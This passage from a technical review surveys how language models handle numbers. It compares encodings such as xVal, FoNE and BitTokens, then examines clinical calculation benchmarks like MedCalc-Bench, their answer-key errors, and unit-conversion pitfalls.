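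xVal's weakness is its range. Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states to a standard size, which removes much of the difference between long vectors, so Kreitner and colleagues note that xVal has to keep its values between −5 and 5. If a dataset goes up to a million, dividing everything by 200,000 brings it into range, but 2 and 3 then become 0.00001 and 0.000015. Golkar and colleagues offer an extension with several vectors for different orders of magnitude, though it hardly changed the temperature forecasts.

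*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) encodes a number as positions on circles, like those that researchers had found inside pre-trained models. Each circle's period is ten times the previous one's, and each position becomes two entries, a cosine and a sine. To read an answer, the method takes the two entries for each digit from the last hidden state and chooses the digit with the closest encoding. It got every one of more than 100,000 test examples right. On six-digit decimal addition, it reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 of the training data that a model using ordinary tokens needed.

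BitTokens, the encoding that Kreitner and colleagues propose, use the 64-bit format in which computers commonly store decimals:

value = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

Here s is the sign bit, E is an exponent stored in 11 bits, and f is a fraction stored in 52 bits. For 2.5, which is 1.25 × 2^1, s is 0, f is 0.25 and E is 1024. Each bit becomes an entry of −1 or 1. The format covers numbers from about 10^−308 to 10^308, with at least 15 significant digits.

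The table shows how the three methods encode 2.5.

| Encoding | What the network receives for 2.5 |
|---|---|
| xVal | 2.5 × one learned vector |
| FoNE | Period 1: 180°, or (−1, 0); period 10: 90°, or (0, 1); period 100: 9°, or (0.99, 0.16); and so on |
| BitTokens | Sign 0; exponent 10000000000; fraction 0100…0 |

With BitTokens, the model predicts all of a number's bits at once. The training loss weights each bit equally, so a number closer to the answer can have a higher loss than one further away. If the answer is 7 (0111 in binary), 8 (1000) has four wrong bits, while 3 (0011) has only one.

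### Why angles make multiplication hard

FoNE makes addition simple because the angles of two numbers add to give the angle of their sum, as they do on the circles inside pre-trained models. Multiplication has no such rule. For example, 12 and 22 share a point on the circle of period 10, but 12 × 38 = 456 and 22 × 38 = 836 have different points on the circle of period 100. To place the product on that circle, the network needs more information about the first factor than its last digit.

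Kreitner and colleagues generalise this with a counting argument. Suppose each circle has P distinguishable positions and a factor can take N values. If the network reads fewer than log N / log P circles, at least two values of that factor will be indistinguishable to it. Multiplying these two values by some second factor gives different products, so the network must get at least one of them wrong.

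This part of the argument does not favour BitTokens over FoNE, because a middle digit of a product depends on many digits of both factors in any notation, including binary. The difference lies in how easily the network can get at those digits. On the circle of period 100, 38 sits at 0.38 of a turn, which mixes the 3 with the 8. To isolate the 3, the network has to subtract a tenth of the position on the circle of period 10:

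0.38 − 0.8/10 = 0.3

In a longer number, each circle mixes one digit with all the lower ones. To multiply, the network has to separate the digits, do the long multiplication and turn the result back into angles. BitTokens avoid the first and last steps because each bit has its own entry. The format also lets the network handle significands and exponents separately. For 2.5 × 6, it can multiply 1.25 by 1.5 and add the exponents 1 and 2, which gives 1.875 × 2^3 = 15.

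Kreitner and colleagues conclude that angles allow no shortcut, but their proof covers only separating the digits before or after multiplying. They also tried taking logarithms before computing the angles. This makes multiplication simple, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but it makes addition hard. They tried to combine the two versions but failed.

### How BitTokens performed

Kreitner and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models (117 million parameters each) from scratch on up to 10 billion tokens. Each model learned six number tasks alongside ordinary web text. The numbers covered the same wide range as in their tests of frontier models. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, then the average number of tokens per multiplication, including the question.

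| Task | Subword tokens | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest or largest | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
| Interval | 99.3 | 99.2 | 32.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 92.7 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |
| Addition | 92.6 | 96.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiplication | 29.0 | 78.4 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Division | 37.9 | 51.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |
| Tokens per multiplication | 31.5 | 49.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

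A small model with BitTokens can evidently multiply long numbers in one forward pass, which no frontier model in the same study did reliably. The comparison gives BitTokens an advantage, because each small model had 30 million training examples of every number task.

FoNE scored 76.7% on addition, well below the perfect results that Zhou and colleagues report. The two results need not conflict, because in the FoNE experiment the numbers could differ by 29 orders of magnitude and one small model had to learn several tasks.

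The angles may also explain less of FoNE's trouble with multiplication than the proof suggests. When Kreitner and colleagues switched BitTokens from base 2 to base 10, the partial-credit score for multiplication fell from 99.2% to 52.6%, so much of the advantage seems to come from binary.

The order of training mattered just as much. The models started with easy multiplications and divisions and moved on to harder ones as they improved. Without this curriculum, BitTokens' partial-credit score fell from 99.1% to 38.5% for multiplication and from 98.9% to 37.6% for division. Single-digit tokenization then scored higher, with 48.4% for multiplication and 56.0% for division.

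The encoding of each number also includes the bits of its reciprocal, which ordinary software computes outside the network, so the model can divide by multiplying. The encoding of 2.5, for example, includes the bits of 0.4. When Kreitner and colleagues left the reciprocal out of the encoding for a model trained only on division, its score fell from 99.5% to 35.1%.

BitTokens did worse than ordinary tokens on calculations with several steps. In models trained on a single task, the partial-credit score for finding a mean was 53.4% with BitTokens, 96.5% with single digits and 97.6% with subword tokens. With BitTokens, the model has to finish the calculation in one forward pass instead of spreading it over several. It managed this when the numbers began with the same digits, as in 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, because only the last few digits then affect the calculation. It did badly on lists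 such as 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9.

### Adding the value to ordinary tokens

A less drastic change keeps the usual digits and adds information about the number's value. Dutulescu and colleagues put an extra token before each number, so that in "they have 14 apples" the model reads a vector for the value 14 and then the digits 1 and 4. A small network computes this vector from the digits, the sign, and the number of digits before and after the decimal point.

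When the model writes a number, the number's value is not yet available, so the model estimates the vector from its hidden state. The model has to be trained using this estimate, which doubles the compute needed for training.

GPT-2, trained from scratch on NUPA tasks with numbers of up to seven digits, gave exactly right answers 68.7% of the time without the extra token and 72.4% with it. Accuracy on addition rose only slightly, from 66.0% to 68.2%, but accuracy on multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%. Another method, in which the model first writes how many digits the answer will have, scored only 63.3% overall but reached 54.5% on multiplication. The training data contained no ordinary text, so the experiment does not show how the extra token would affect a general language model.

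*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that combines angles with a rough magnitude:

encoding of x = weighted cosines and sines of |x| + learned function of log₁₀(|x| + 1) + vector for the sign

One version replaces the number's token with this encoding. The other adds the encoding to the ordinary text tokens, so the model still receives the original digits.

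### Rewarding near misses

The usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the next digit should be 4 and a model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to 5 or to 9, although 5 is much closer to 4.

Number Token Loss, which Zausinger and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a term that takes this distance into account. One way to do so is to compare the correct digit with the average of the predicted digits, weighted by their probabilities:

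0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

The squared errors are 0.16 and 4, so training would push harder against the 9. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, the added term makes arithmetic more accurate than the usual loss alone. It leaves the tokenizer and network unchanged. But the distance between digits does not always match the distance between numbers. If the answer is 200 and the model writes 199, the number is off by only 1, yet the last two digits are each off by 9.

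Yuchi and colleagues' probe loss has a similar purpose, but it trains the hidden states to represent which number is larger instead of scoring the digits the model writes.

### A calculator inside the network

*IGC* describes a calculator placed after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At the end of the user's question, a small trained component extracts the two numbers and the operation from the hidden states. Fixed code then calculates the exact result, and another trained component feeds it into the hidden states of the tokens that follow. Learned gates control how strongly the result affects each token and can block it when a question needs no arithmetic.

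Training changes only the 17 million parameters of the added components. Gradients cannot pass back through the calculator because it works with discrete digits, so the component that reads the question must be trained on examples labelled with the right numbers and operation.

On a benchmark of arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits, the modified model got 99% of the answers right. Llama with as many added trainable parameters but no calculator got 70%. The difference was greatest in multiplication, where the modified model got 99% and Llama got 22%.

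The model needs no extra tokens or outside software, but it still has to identify the right calculation. Each question followed a simple template with one operation, and *IGC* leaves word problems to future work. The calculator also has a fixed maximum number length, ten digits in these experiments.

### Changing a model that already exists

Fine-tuning can improve a pre-trained model's arithmetic without a new encoding. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of all their NUPA tasks. After only 800 training steps, the model matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them, including adding decimals and finding the larger number. It improved little on tasks about individual digits.

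They then tried adding some of the changes that had helped small models. The table gives the percentage of sums of five- to eight-digit numbers that were exactly right.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Whole numbers | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 47 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning with single-digit tokens | 59 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning with single-digit tokens and reversed digits | 20 | 30 |
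| Fine-tuning without position information | 4 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning without position information, with single-digit tokens and reversed digits | 35 | 38 |

Every change did worse than plain fine-tuning, and most left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the changes disrupt behaviour the model has already learned. A model trained from scratch would not have this problem. Llama's attention heads and neurons, however, developed to process numbers in groups of up to three digits, in the usual order and with the usual position information. A new format gives those components unfamiliar input, and a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough to adapt them.

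This explanation also fits two changes that did work in Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping digits from the right helped without retraining and used tokens the model already had. The built-in calculator did not change the original weights. Yang and colleagues did not test xVal, FoNE or BitTokens, so their results give reason to expect difficulties with these encodings but do not show that they would fail.

Teaching Llama to write out a prescribed procedure was more successful. Its accuracy at multiplying three-digit fractions was 88%, compared with 20% after fine-tuning on direct answers, but each answer took about 17 times as long.

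### What adoption would cost

No released frontier model appears to be documented as using a single-token number encoding. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, and none used one. The newer open models Motif 3 and Trinity Large still split numbers into groups of up to three digits. A closed model could use a single-token encoding without its maker saying so.

To adopt BitTokens, a developer would probably have to train a new model from the start, with an extra output layer and a separate loss for numbers. The software around the model would also have to find every number in a text and determine whether to treat it as a value, because dates, telephone numbers and software versions contain digits but their numerical values are often irrelevant. The rule Kreitner and colleagues used does not read scientific notation as a single number.

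Encoding a number by its value also loses how the number was written. A price of 2.50 euros and a length of 2.5 m would have the same number encoding, so the model would need another way to know how many decimals to write. A 20-digit order number would lose its last few digits, because the 64-bit format cannot store all 20. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals.

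They have also not tested how BitTokens affect a large model's ability to recall numerical facts or solve word problems. Developers would have to take on these costs and risks even though their models already get most everyday calculations right by writing out the steps or using code.

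## Clinical calculations from patient notes

A medical calculator is a fixed rule that turns facts about a patient into a number, such as an estimate of kidney function or a risk of blood clots. Doctors usually type the facts into a website such as MDCalc, which does the arithmetic. A language model that works from the patient's notes has to recall the rule, find the right facts among many others, convert them to the right units and do the arithmetic itself.

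Some calculators are equations, which combine measurements into a value such as a concentration or a dose. Others are scores, which add points for each criterion the patient meets. The HEART score for chest pain, for example, gives one point for an age of 45 to 64 and two for older patients, then adds points for the heart tracing, a blood test and other criteria, up to a total of 10. Adding the points is easy, but some criteria require judgement, such as deciding how suspicious the patient's symptoms are.

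### One estimate, four possible mistakes

The Cockcroft–Gault equation estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Doctors use it to adjust the doses of some drugs. For a man, it is

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

and for a woman the result is 15% lower. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL:

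(140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.2) = 5,040 / 86.4 = 58.3 mL/min

The 72 in the denominator is a constant that happens to equal this man's weight. The table shows the answer a model would give if it made one mistake.

| Step | Example of a mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the formula | Applies the reduction for women | 49.6 |
| Extract the values | Uses an older creatinine result of 1.0 mg/dL | 70.0 |
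| Match the units | Enters a weight of 159 pounds as 159 kg | 128.8 |
| Compute | Divides 5,040 by 86.4 incorrectly | 68.3 |

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a real extraction error by the open model GLM-4.7. A 51-year-old man had a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. The correct estimate of kidney function, 30.3 mL/min, used the second value. GLM-4.7 used the first, which doubled the estimate. When asked about the dates, it described both visits correctly but counted the clinic visit as the patient's first admission.

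The choice of weight can also change the answer. The rule in MedCalc-Bench, the main test of these skills, is to use the lower of actual and ideal weight if the patient's body mass index is normal. For a 72 kg man who is 178 cm tall, that is his actual weight. If he were 170 cm tall, it would be his ideal weight, 65.9 kg, and the estimate would fall to 53.4 mL/min.

### Notes, answers and scoring in MedCalc-Bench

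*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 calculators that MDCalc lists as popular, of which 36 are equations and 19 are points scores. In each of the 1,047 test questions, the model must calculate one value from a patient note, which is about 530 words long on average. The equations require 1 to 7 facts from the note, and the points scores require 3 to 31.

MedCalc-Bench took the notes for 34 of its calculators from a public collection of more than 180,000, including case reports and exam questions. GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. Notes for ten more calculators, all equations, were generated from templates, and clinicians wrote the notes for the last 11, which are points scores. A program then calculated every answer from the extracted values.

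A model's answer must match exactly if it is a points score or a date. Answers to other equations can be up to 5% off, so any answer between 55.4 and 61.2 would pass in the example above.

GPT-4, the best model in 2024, got 20.8% of the questions right when it answered directly, 37.9% when it wrote out its working, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a solved example for the same calculator. With the example, it got 77.5% of the questions on physical measurements right but only 27.5% of those on illness severity scores.

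Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the wrong answers by their first error, and found its classification correct in 89% of a sample of 200. The table covers the runs in which the models wrote out their working. It gives the percentage of all questions that each model got wrong for each of the three main reasons.

| Model | Solved example | Wrong rule or formula | Wrong values | Wrong arithmetic |
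|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 35 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 38 | 24 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 43 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 20 | 12 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 72 | 11 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 32 | 33 | 17 |

Without an example, every model's main problem was not knowing the rule. Arithmetic errors became more common with the example, but they were counted only when the formula was right, so the increase does not show that the example made the models worse at arithmetic. In one arithmetic error, GPT-4 used the right formula and values for LDL cholesterol but calculated 215 − 10 − 385/5 as 142 instead of 128.

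### Errors in the answer key

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the benchmark's original test set in three stages and found that many of its reference answers were wrong.

First, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each answer five times, with access to web search and the values behind the answer. Gemini rejected 279 answers (26.6%) in at least four of the five reviews. It then worked out each answer again five times from only the note and the question, using web search and code. The researchers kept the result if the runs largely agreed, which gave new answers to 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 Gemini concluded that the note did not allow an answer. These two groups make up 27.3% of the test set.

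Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions themselves. The new answers agreed with theirs in 74% of cases, and the original answers did in 20%. These questions were among the worst in the test set, so the original answers were much more reliable overall than in this sample. For most point-based scores, Ye and colleagues counted answers as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point, which is more lenient than the benchmark's own rule.

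The errors came from both the extracted values and the calculator code. One question involved a blood test result that depends on albumin. The note did not give an albumin level, and GPT-4 had used a haemoglobin value of 17.1 g/dL instead. Another question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code. One was a misspelling of "liver disease" that left the points for that condition out of every patient's score on an index of chronic illnesses.

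Some questions have more than one defensible answer, because a note may cover several months when the question doesn't specify a date, or because official guidance can change. For example, to convert a high dose of methadone to the equivalent dose of morphine, older US guidance multiplies it by 12, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7.

The faulty answers made models look worse than they were. Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models on the 887 questions in early 2026. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. But most of the corrected answers came from Gemini, so the higher scores could partly reflect mistakes the models share with it.

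Wrong answers also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the original answers and another on the new ones, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The two copies differed by at most 1.9 points on later versions of the benchmark and on a general medical exam.

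### Which version a score refers to

MedCalc-Bench now exists in several versions, and their scores are not directly comparable.

| Version | Test questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, v1.0 (2024) | 1,047 | |
| Cleaned by Wang and colleagues (2025) | 940 | Removes faulty questions |
| Relabelled by Ye and colleagues (2025) | 887 | New answers, including "unknown" |
| v1.2 (November 2025) | 1,100 | Replaces about 70% of the test questions and annotations |
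| MedCalc-Bench Verified (since December 2025) | 1,100 | Further corrections by the benchmark's developers |

The training sets differ too, with 10,053 questions in v1.0 and 10,538 in release 1.0.7 of the Verified version.

The benchmark version can affect a score more than the choice of model does. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning and Python scored 62.6% on v1.0 and 80.5% on v1.2. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the same model without naming the version, which Ye and colleagues infer was v1.0.

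### Right answers with wrong steps

A model can also pass a question despite making an error. If it reads the 72 kg man's weight as 70 kg, it will estimate his clearance at 56.7 mL/min, which is within 5% of the correct answer.

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. A response counts as correct only if it passes all four checks. On the paper's cleaned version of the benchmark, this scoring method reduced GPT-4o's score from 62.7% to 43.6%.

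Hidden mistakes probably explain only part of that drop. Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% margin with a much stricter rule, under which an answer given to two decimal places must be within 0.005. The checking model can also reject a correct step, and a response can fail at any of four checks. On 46 questions, the checking model agreed with medical experts 90% of the time about the formula but only 78% of the time about the extracted values. Two experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on each.

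### Current results

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 61 models in 71 configurations on 1,100 MedCalc-Bench questions. Without tools, the average score was 43.9%, but this includes many small models and is a poor guide to how well the best ones perform. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 led the overall ranking for tasks with checkable answers, though most of the medical tests in that ranking involve no calculation.

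Systems with tools or a supplied formula do much better. The table includes results from *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), all on the Verified version.

| System | Help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | None | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, written working | None | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | One solved example | 62.7% |
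| GLM-4.7 (275 questions) | Formula in the prompt, Python available | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | 86.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues' system | A prepared program for each calculator | 86.7% |

The last three scores are too close to rank, because a score near 87% on 1,100 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point from chance alone.

A perfect score may be impossible even on the Verified version. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong even with the formula and detailed instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the other 58 failures to errors in the benchmark's answers or scoring, and 10 to ambiguous questions. If GPT-5.2 also solved every question that GLM-4.6V did, it would score at least 94.7%, or 97.4% if those 29 questions counted as correct.

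The 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench are also a small part of what doctors use. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) introduced a benchmark with more than 700 calculation tasks from various specialties and a reinforcement learning environment. After training in that environment, Qwen2.5-32B had the best results reported at the time on both benchmarks.

### Which errors each remedy removes

The next table compares scores with and without each remedy. The rows use different models and questions, so the gains show only roughly how much each remedy helps.

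| Remedy | Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | GPT-4, v1.0 | 37.9% | 48.5% |
| Formula in the prompt | GLM-4.6V, Verified | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| Prepared calculators | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Verified | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B, 50 disputed questions from v1.0 | 28% | 51.9% |

The gain from the formula may understate its value, because GLM-4.6V could use Python in both conditions and may have done some of its arithmetic that way.

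Wang and colleagues measured how formulas and code affect each type of error. Their system, MedRaC, looks up the formula in a library and has the model write Python code for the calculation. The table shows the number of errors Llama 3.1 8B made on the 940 cleaned questions, as counted by a language model. One answer can contain several errors.

| Error | Written working | Formula only | Code only | Formula and code |
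|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Wrong adjustment for sex, age or similar | 148 | 44 | 93 | 43 |
| Wrong unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Missing value | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but did not help the model choose the right formula. It also did little to reduce unit errors, since a program calculates with whatever number the model gives it. Supplying the formula nearly halved the unit errors, perhaps because the formula specifies the units of its inputs. Errors from misunderstanding the patient's case fell by only about a quarter, even with both code and the formula.

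With prepared calculators, the model no longer has to write the formula as code for each patient. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write one program per calculator from published rules, test it on eight training examples and repair it if necessary. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B then extracts the values from each note, and the program calculates the result. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goodell and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* as evidence that giving language models clinical calculation tools can substantially reduce numerical errors.

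Even with the correct values, the prepared calculators gave the right answer only 94.9% of the time. One was supposed to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into another steroid, but it first searched the drug's name for "cortisone" and found it inside "hydrocortisone". It therefore used the conversion for cortisone and gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The same error would affect every patient on hydrocortisone, but a single correction would fix it for all of them.

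The programs caused 66 of the system's 146 errors, and extraction caused the other 80. The extraction model got 97.5% of values right, but a single wrong value can make the final answer wrong. One patient with chest pain had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model did not infer that he had high cholesterol, so the program counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a HEART score of 4 instead of 5.

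Reinforcement learning could in principle reduce any of these errors, since it rewards only the final result, but the published scores do not show which errors it removes. Some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, which Ye and colleagues also rewarded. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with further training had the best result in Krohn-Grimberghe's survey, 74.0% on v1.0. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that supplying the formula does better, but this compares a v1.0 score with scores on the Verified version. If 27% of the original answers are wrong, a model that was always right would score only about 73% on v1.0. A model trained on answers from the same source could score higher by learning to reproduce their mistakes.

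## Which failures carry over to medical numbers

MedCalc-Bench tests the use of medical formulas, but doctors also look up blood pressures, check when a fever began and count how often a patient's heart was beating too fast. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinicNumRobBench, a benchmark for these simpler skills.

### Vital signs in three formats

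Nguyen and colleagues selected 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Each patient had 1 to 50 sets of vital signs, such as temperature, heart rate and blood pressure. A program wrote the same measurements in three formats. The structured format is a list of labelled fields, like an export from a hospital's computer system. The fixed template uses one standard sentence per record. The note-style format uses wording from about 2,300 real patient notes, so it often abbreviates "heart rate" to "HR" or leaves out units.

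| Operation | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 240 | What was the heart rate at a given time? |
| Arithmetic | 600 | What was the mean arterial pressure at a given time? |
| Comparison | 383 | When did the oxygen saturation first drop below a threshold? |
| Counting | 201 | In how many records was the shock index above 0.7? |

Mean arterial pressure is the lower blood pressure reading plus a third of the gap between the two readings, so 120/80 gives 93.3. The shock index is the heart rate divided by the upper reading. The questions in the table add up to 1,424, but the paper's total is 1,624. Each of the three arithmetic groups has 200 questions, so the paper's total may count one of them twice.

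The prompt told the models to think step by step, so they did not answer directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 17 models, first in the structured format and then in the note-style format.

| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 93.5 | 86.7 / 72.2 | 78.6 / 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 / 96.3 | 96.7 / 92.5 | 95.3 / 83.0 | 82.6 / 71.6 |
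| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 96.3 | 96.0 / 92.2 | 93.7 / 79.4 | 73.6 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 100 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 94.3 | 94.3 / 77.3 | 76.6 / 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 89.6 | 89.2 / 82.3 | 67.4 / 52.7 | 60.2 / 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 / 88.8 | 60.8 / 66.3 | 18.4 / 25.5 | 15.9 / 20.9 |

All but one of the 17 models scored above 85% on retrieval in the structured format. Comparison and counting were much harder, probably because the model has to check every record instead of finding one.

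Some of the comparison errors may come from the scoring. The answer must match the reference date and time exactly, so a model that finds the right record but writes the time differently gets no credit. This could explain why MedGemma, a medical model, scored only 1.6%, when picking a record at random would be right 12.5% of the time if a patient had eight records.

Ties may also cause errors. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99 to 100% when finding the first value above or below a threshold, but about 90% when finding the highest or lowest value. A patient's highest oxygen saturation can easily occur in several records, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no rule for choosing between them.

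Nguyen and colleagues conclude that finding the first value below a threshold is the hardest kind of comparison. In the fixed template, 9 of the 14 models with separate figures had their lowest score on these questions. But the strongest models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B with reasoning, got them all right.

### Why note-style text is harder

To find out which features of real notes cause errors, Nguyen and colleagues changed the fixed template one feature at a time and repeated the counting questions. They mainly blame abbreviations and missing units. Averaged over 14 models, abbreviations lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, missing units by 1.4 and the two together by 4.8. The evidence about units is weak, because changing the punctuation between values lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.8 points.

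Abbreviations and missing units explain little of the drop in the stronger models. GPT-4.1-mini lost about 3 points when the fixed template used abbreviations and omitted units, but about 10 points in the note-style format. Length may account for some of the rest, since the note-style texts average 1,480 tokens and the fixed-template texts 551.

The program that filled in the notes also made mistakes in 4 of the 100 outputs that the researchers checked by hand. If each output was a single record, a patient with eight records would have at least one faulty record about 28% of the time. Not every fault would affect the answer, but some of the models' apparent errors could be errors in the notes.

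### What medical training does to numeracy

Six of the 17 models are general models trained further on medical text. The table compares their scores in the structured format with those of the models they started from.

| Medical model | Starting model | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5-mini | 75.8 → 22.0 | 53.3 → 29.5 | 55.2 → 15.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 79.2 → 71.3 | 63.5 → 1.6 | 41.8 → 15.9 |
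| Meditron3 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2 → 83.3 | 67.4 → 36.3 | 60.2 → 50.3 |
| Meditron3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 → 43.3 | 18.4 → 2.4 | 15.9 → 15.4 |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 → 66.7 | 18.4 → 27.2 | 15.9 → 31.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 → 59.8 | 18.4 → 49.6 | 15.9 → 35.3 |

The first four models got worse at everything in the table. UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, whose medical training included written reasoning, got better at comparison and counting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training protects numeracy. But most of these gains disappeared in note-style text. UltraMedical did worse there than Llama 3.1 on every operation, and HuatuoGPT-o1 kept only small leads in comparison and counting.

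MediPhi's large drop in arithmetic may not come entirely from its medical training. The results list its starting model with reasoning switched on, so the two models may have answered under different conditions. All six medical models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Conversion factors that depend on the substance

Laboratories report how much of a substance is in the blood either by mass, often in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or by number of molecules, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A millimole contains the same number of molecules whatever the substance, but some molecules are heavier than others. The conversion therefore depends on the molar mass:

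value in mg/dL = value in mmol/L × molar mass in g/mol / 10

A model that can convert mmol/L to mg/dL for one substance can still get another wrong, because the conversion factor depends on the substance. The factor is 18 for glucose and 11.312 for creatinine (Shi, Prins and colleagues, 2021, *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*). For triglycerides, a type of fat, it is 88.57 (Samadian, McManus and Wilkinson, 2014, *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data*).

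| Measurement | Right factor | Factor for the other substance |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, 5.0 mmol/L | × 18 = 90 mg/dL | × 11.312 = 56.6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine, 0.10 mmol/L | × 11.312 = 1.13 mg/dL | × 18 = 1.80 mg/dL |

With the wrong conversion factor, a normal glucose level looks like low blood sugar, and a normal creatinine level looks like a kidney problem. For the 70-year-old man in the Cockcroft–Gault example, the estimated clearance would fall from 62 to 39 mL/min.

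This mistake is hard to spot because both answers are plausible. They differ by a factor of 1.6, so a check for power-of-ten errors would miss it. Leaving out the conversion is easier to notice. Wang and colleagues give the example of entering a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL. Entering 134 gives the same man a clearance of 0.5 mL/min, while the correct value of 1.52 mg/dL gives 46 mL/min.

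Hospital data makes unit errors more likely. *SurvBench* (2025), a system for preparing hospital records, has to handle weights in pounds and kilograms and laboratory results in mg/dL and mmol/L, sometimes within one database. In Belgian records, Shi and colleagues found misspelt units and blood pressures with too many or too few zeros, such as 16,000 for 160. Samadian and colleagues show a table without units from an American hospital. It lists one patient's height as 1.82 and weight as 177, meaning metres and pounds. A model that read the weight as kilograms would calculate a body mass index of 53 instead of 24.

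It is unclear how often language models convert units using the factor for the wrong substance. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct formula and values for MedCalc-Bench questions and had them write code. Many of the remaining errors were unit conversions the models invented. The researchers expect results in mmol/L to cause more such errors, but they could not test this because the benchmark follows American conventions.

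### Why a tenfold dose error matters

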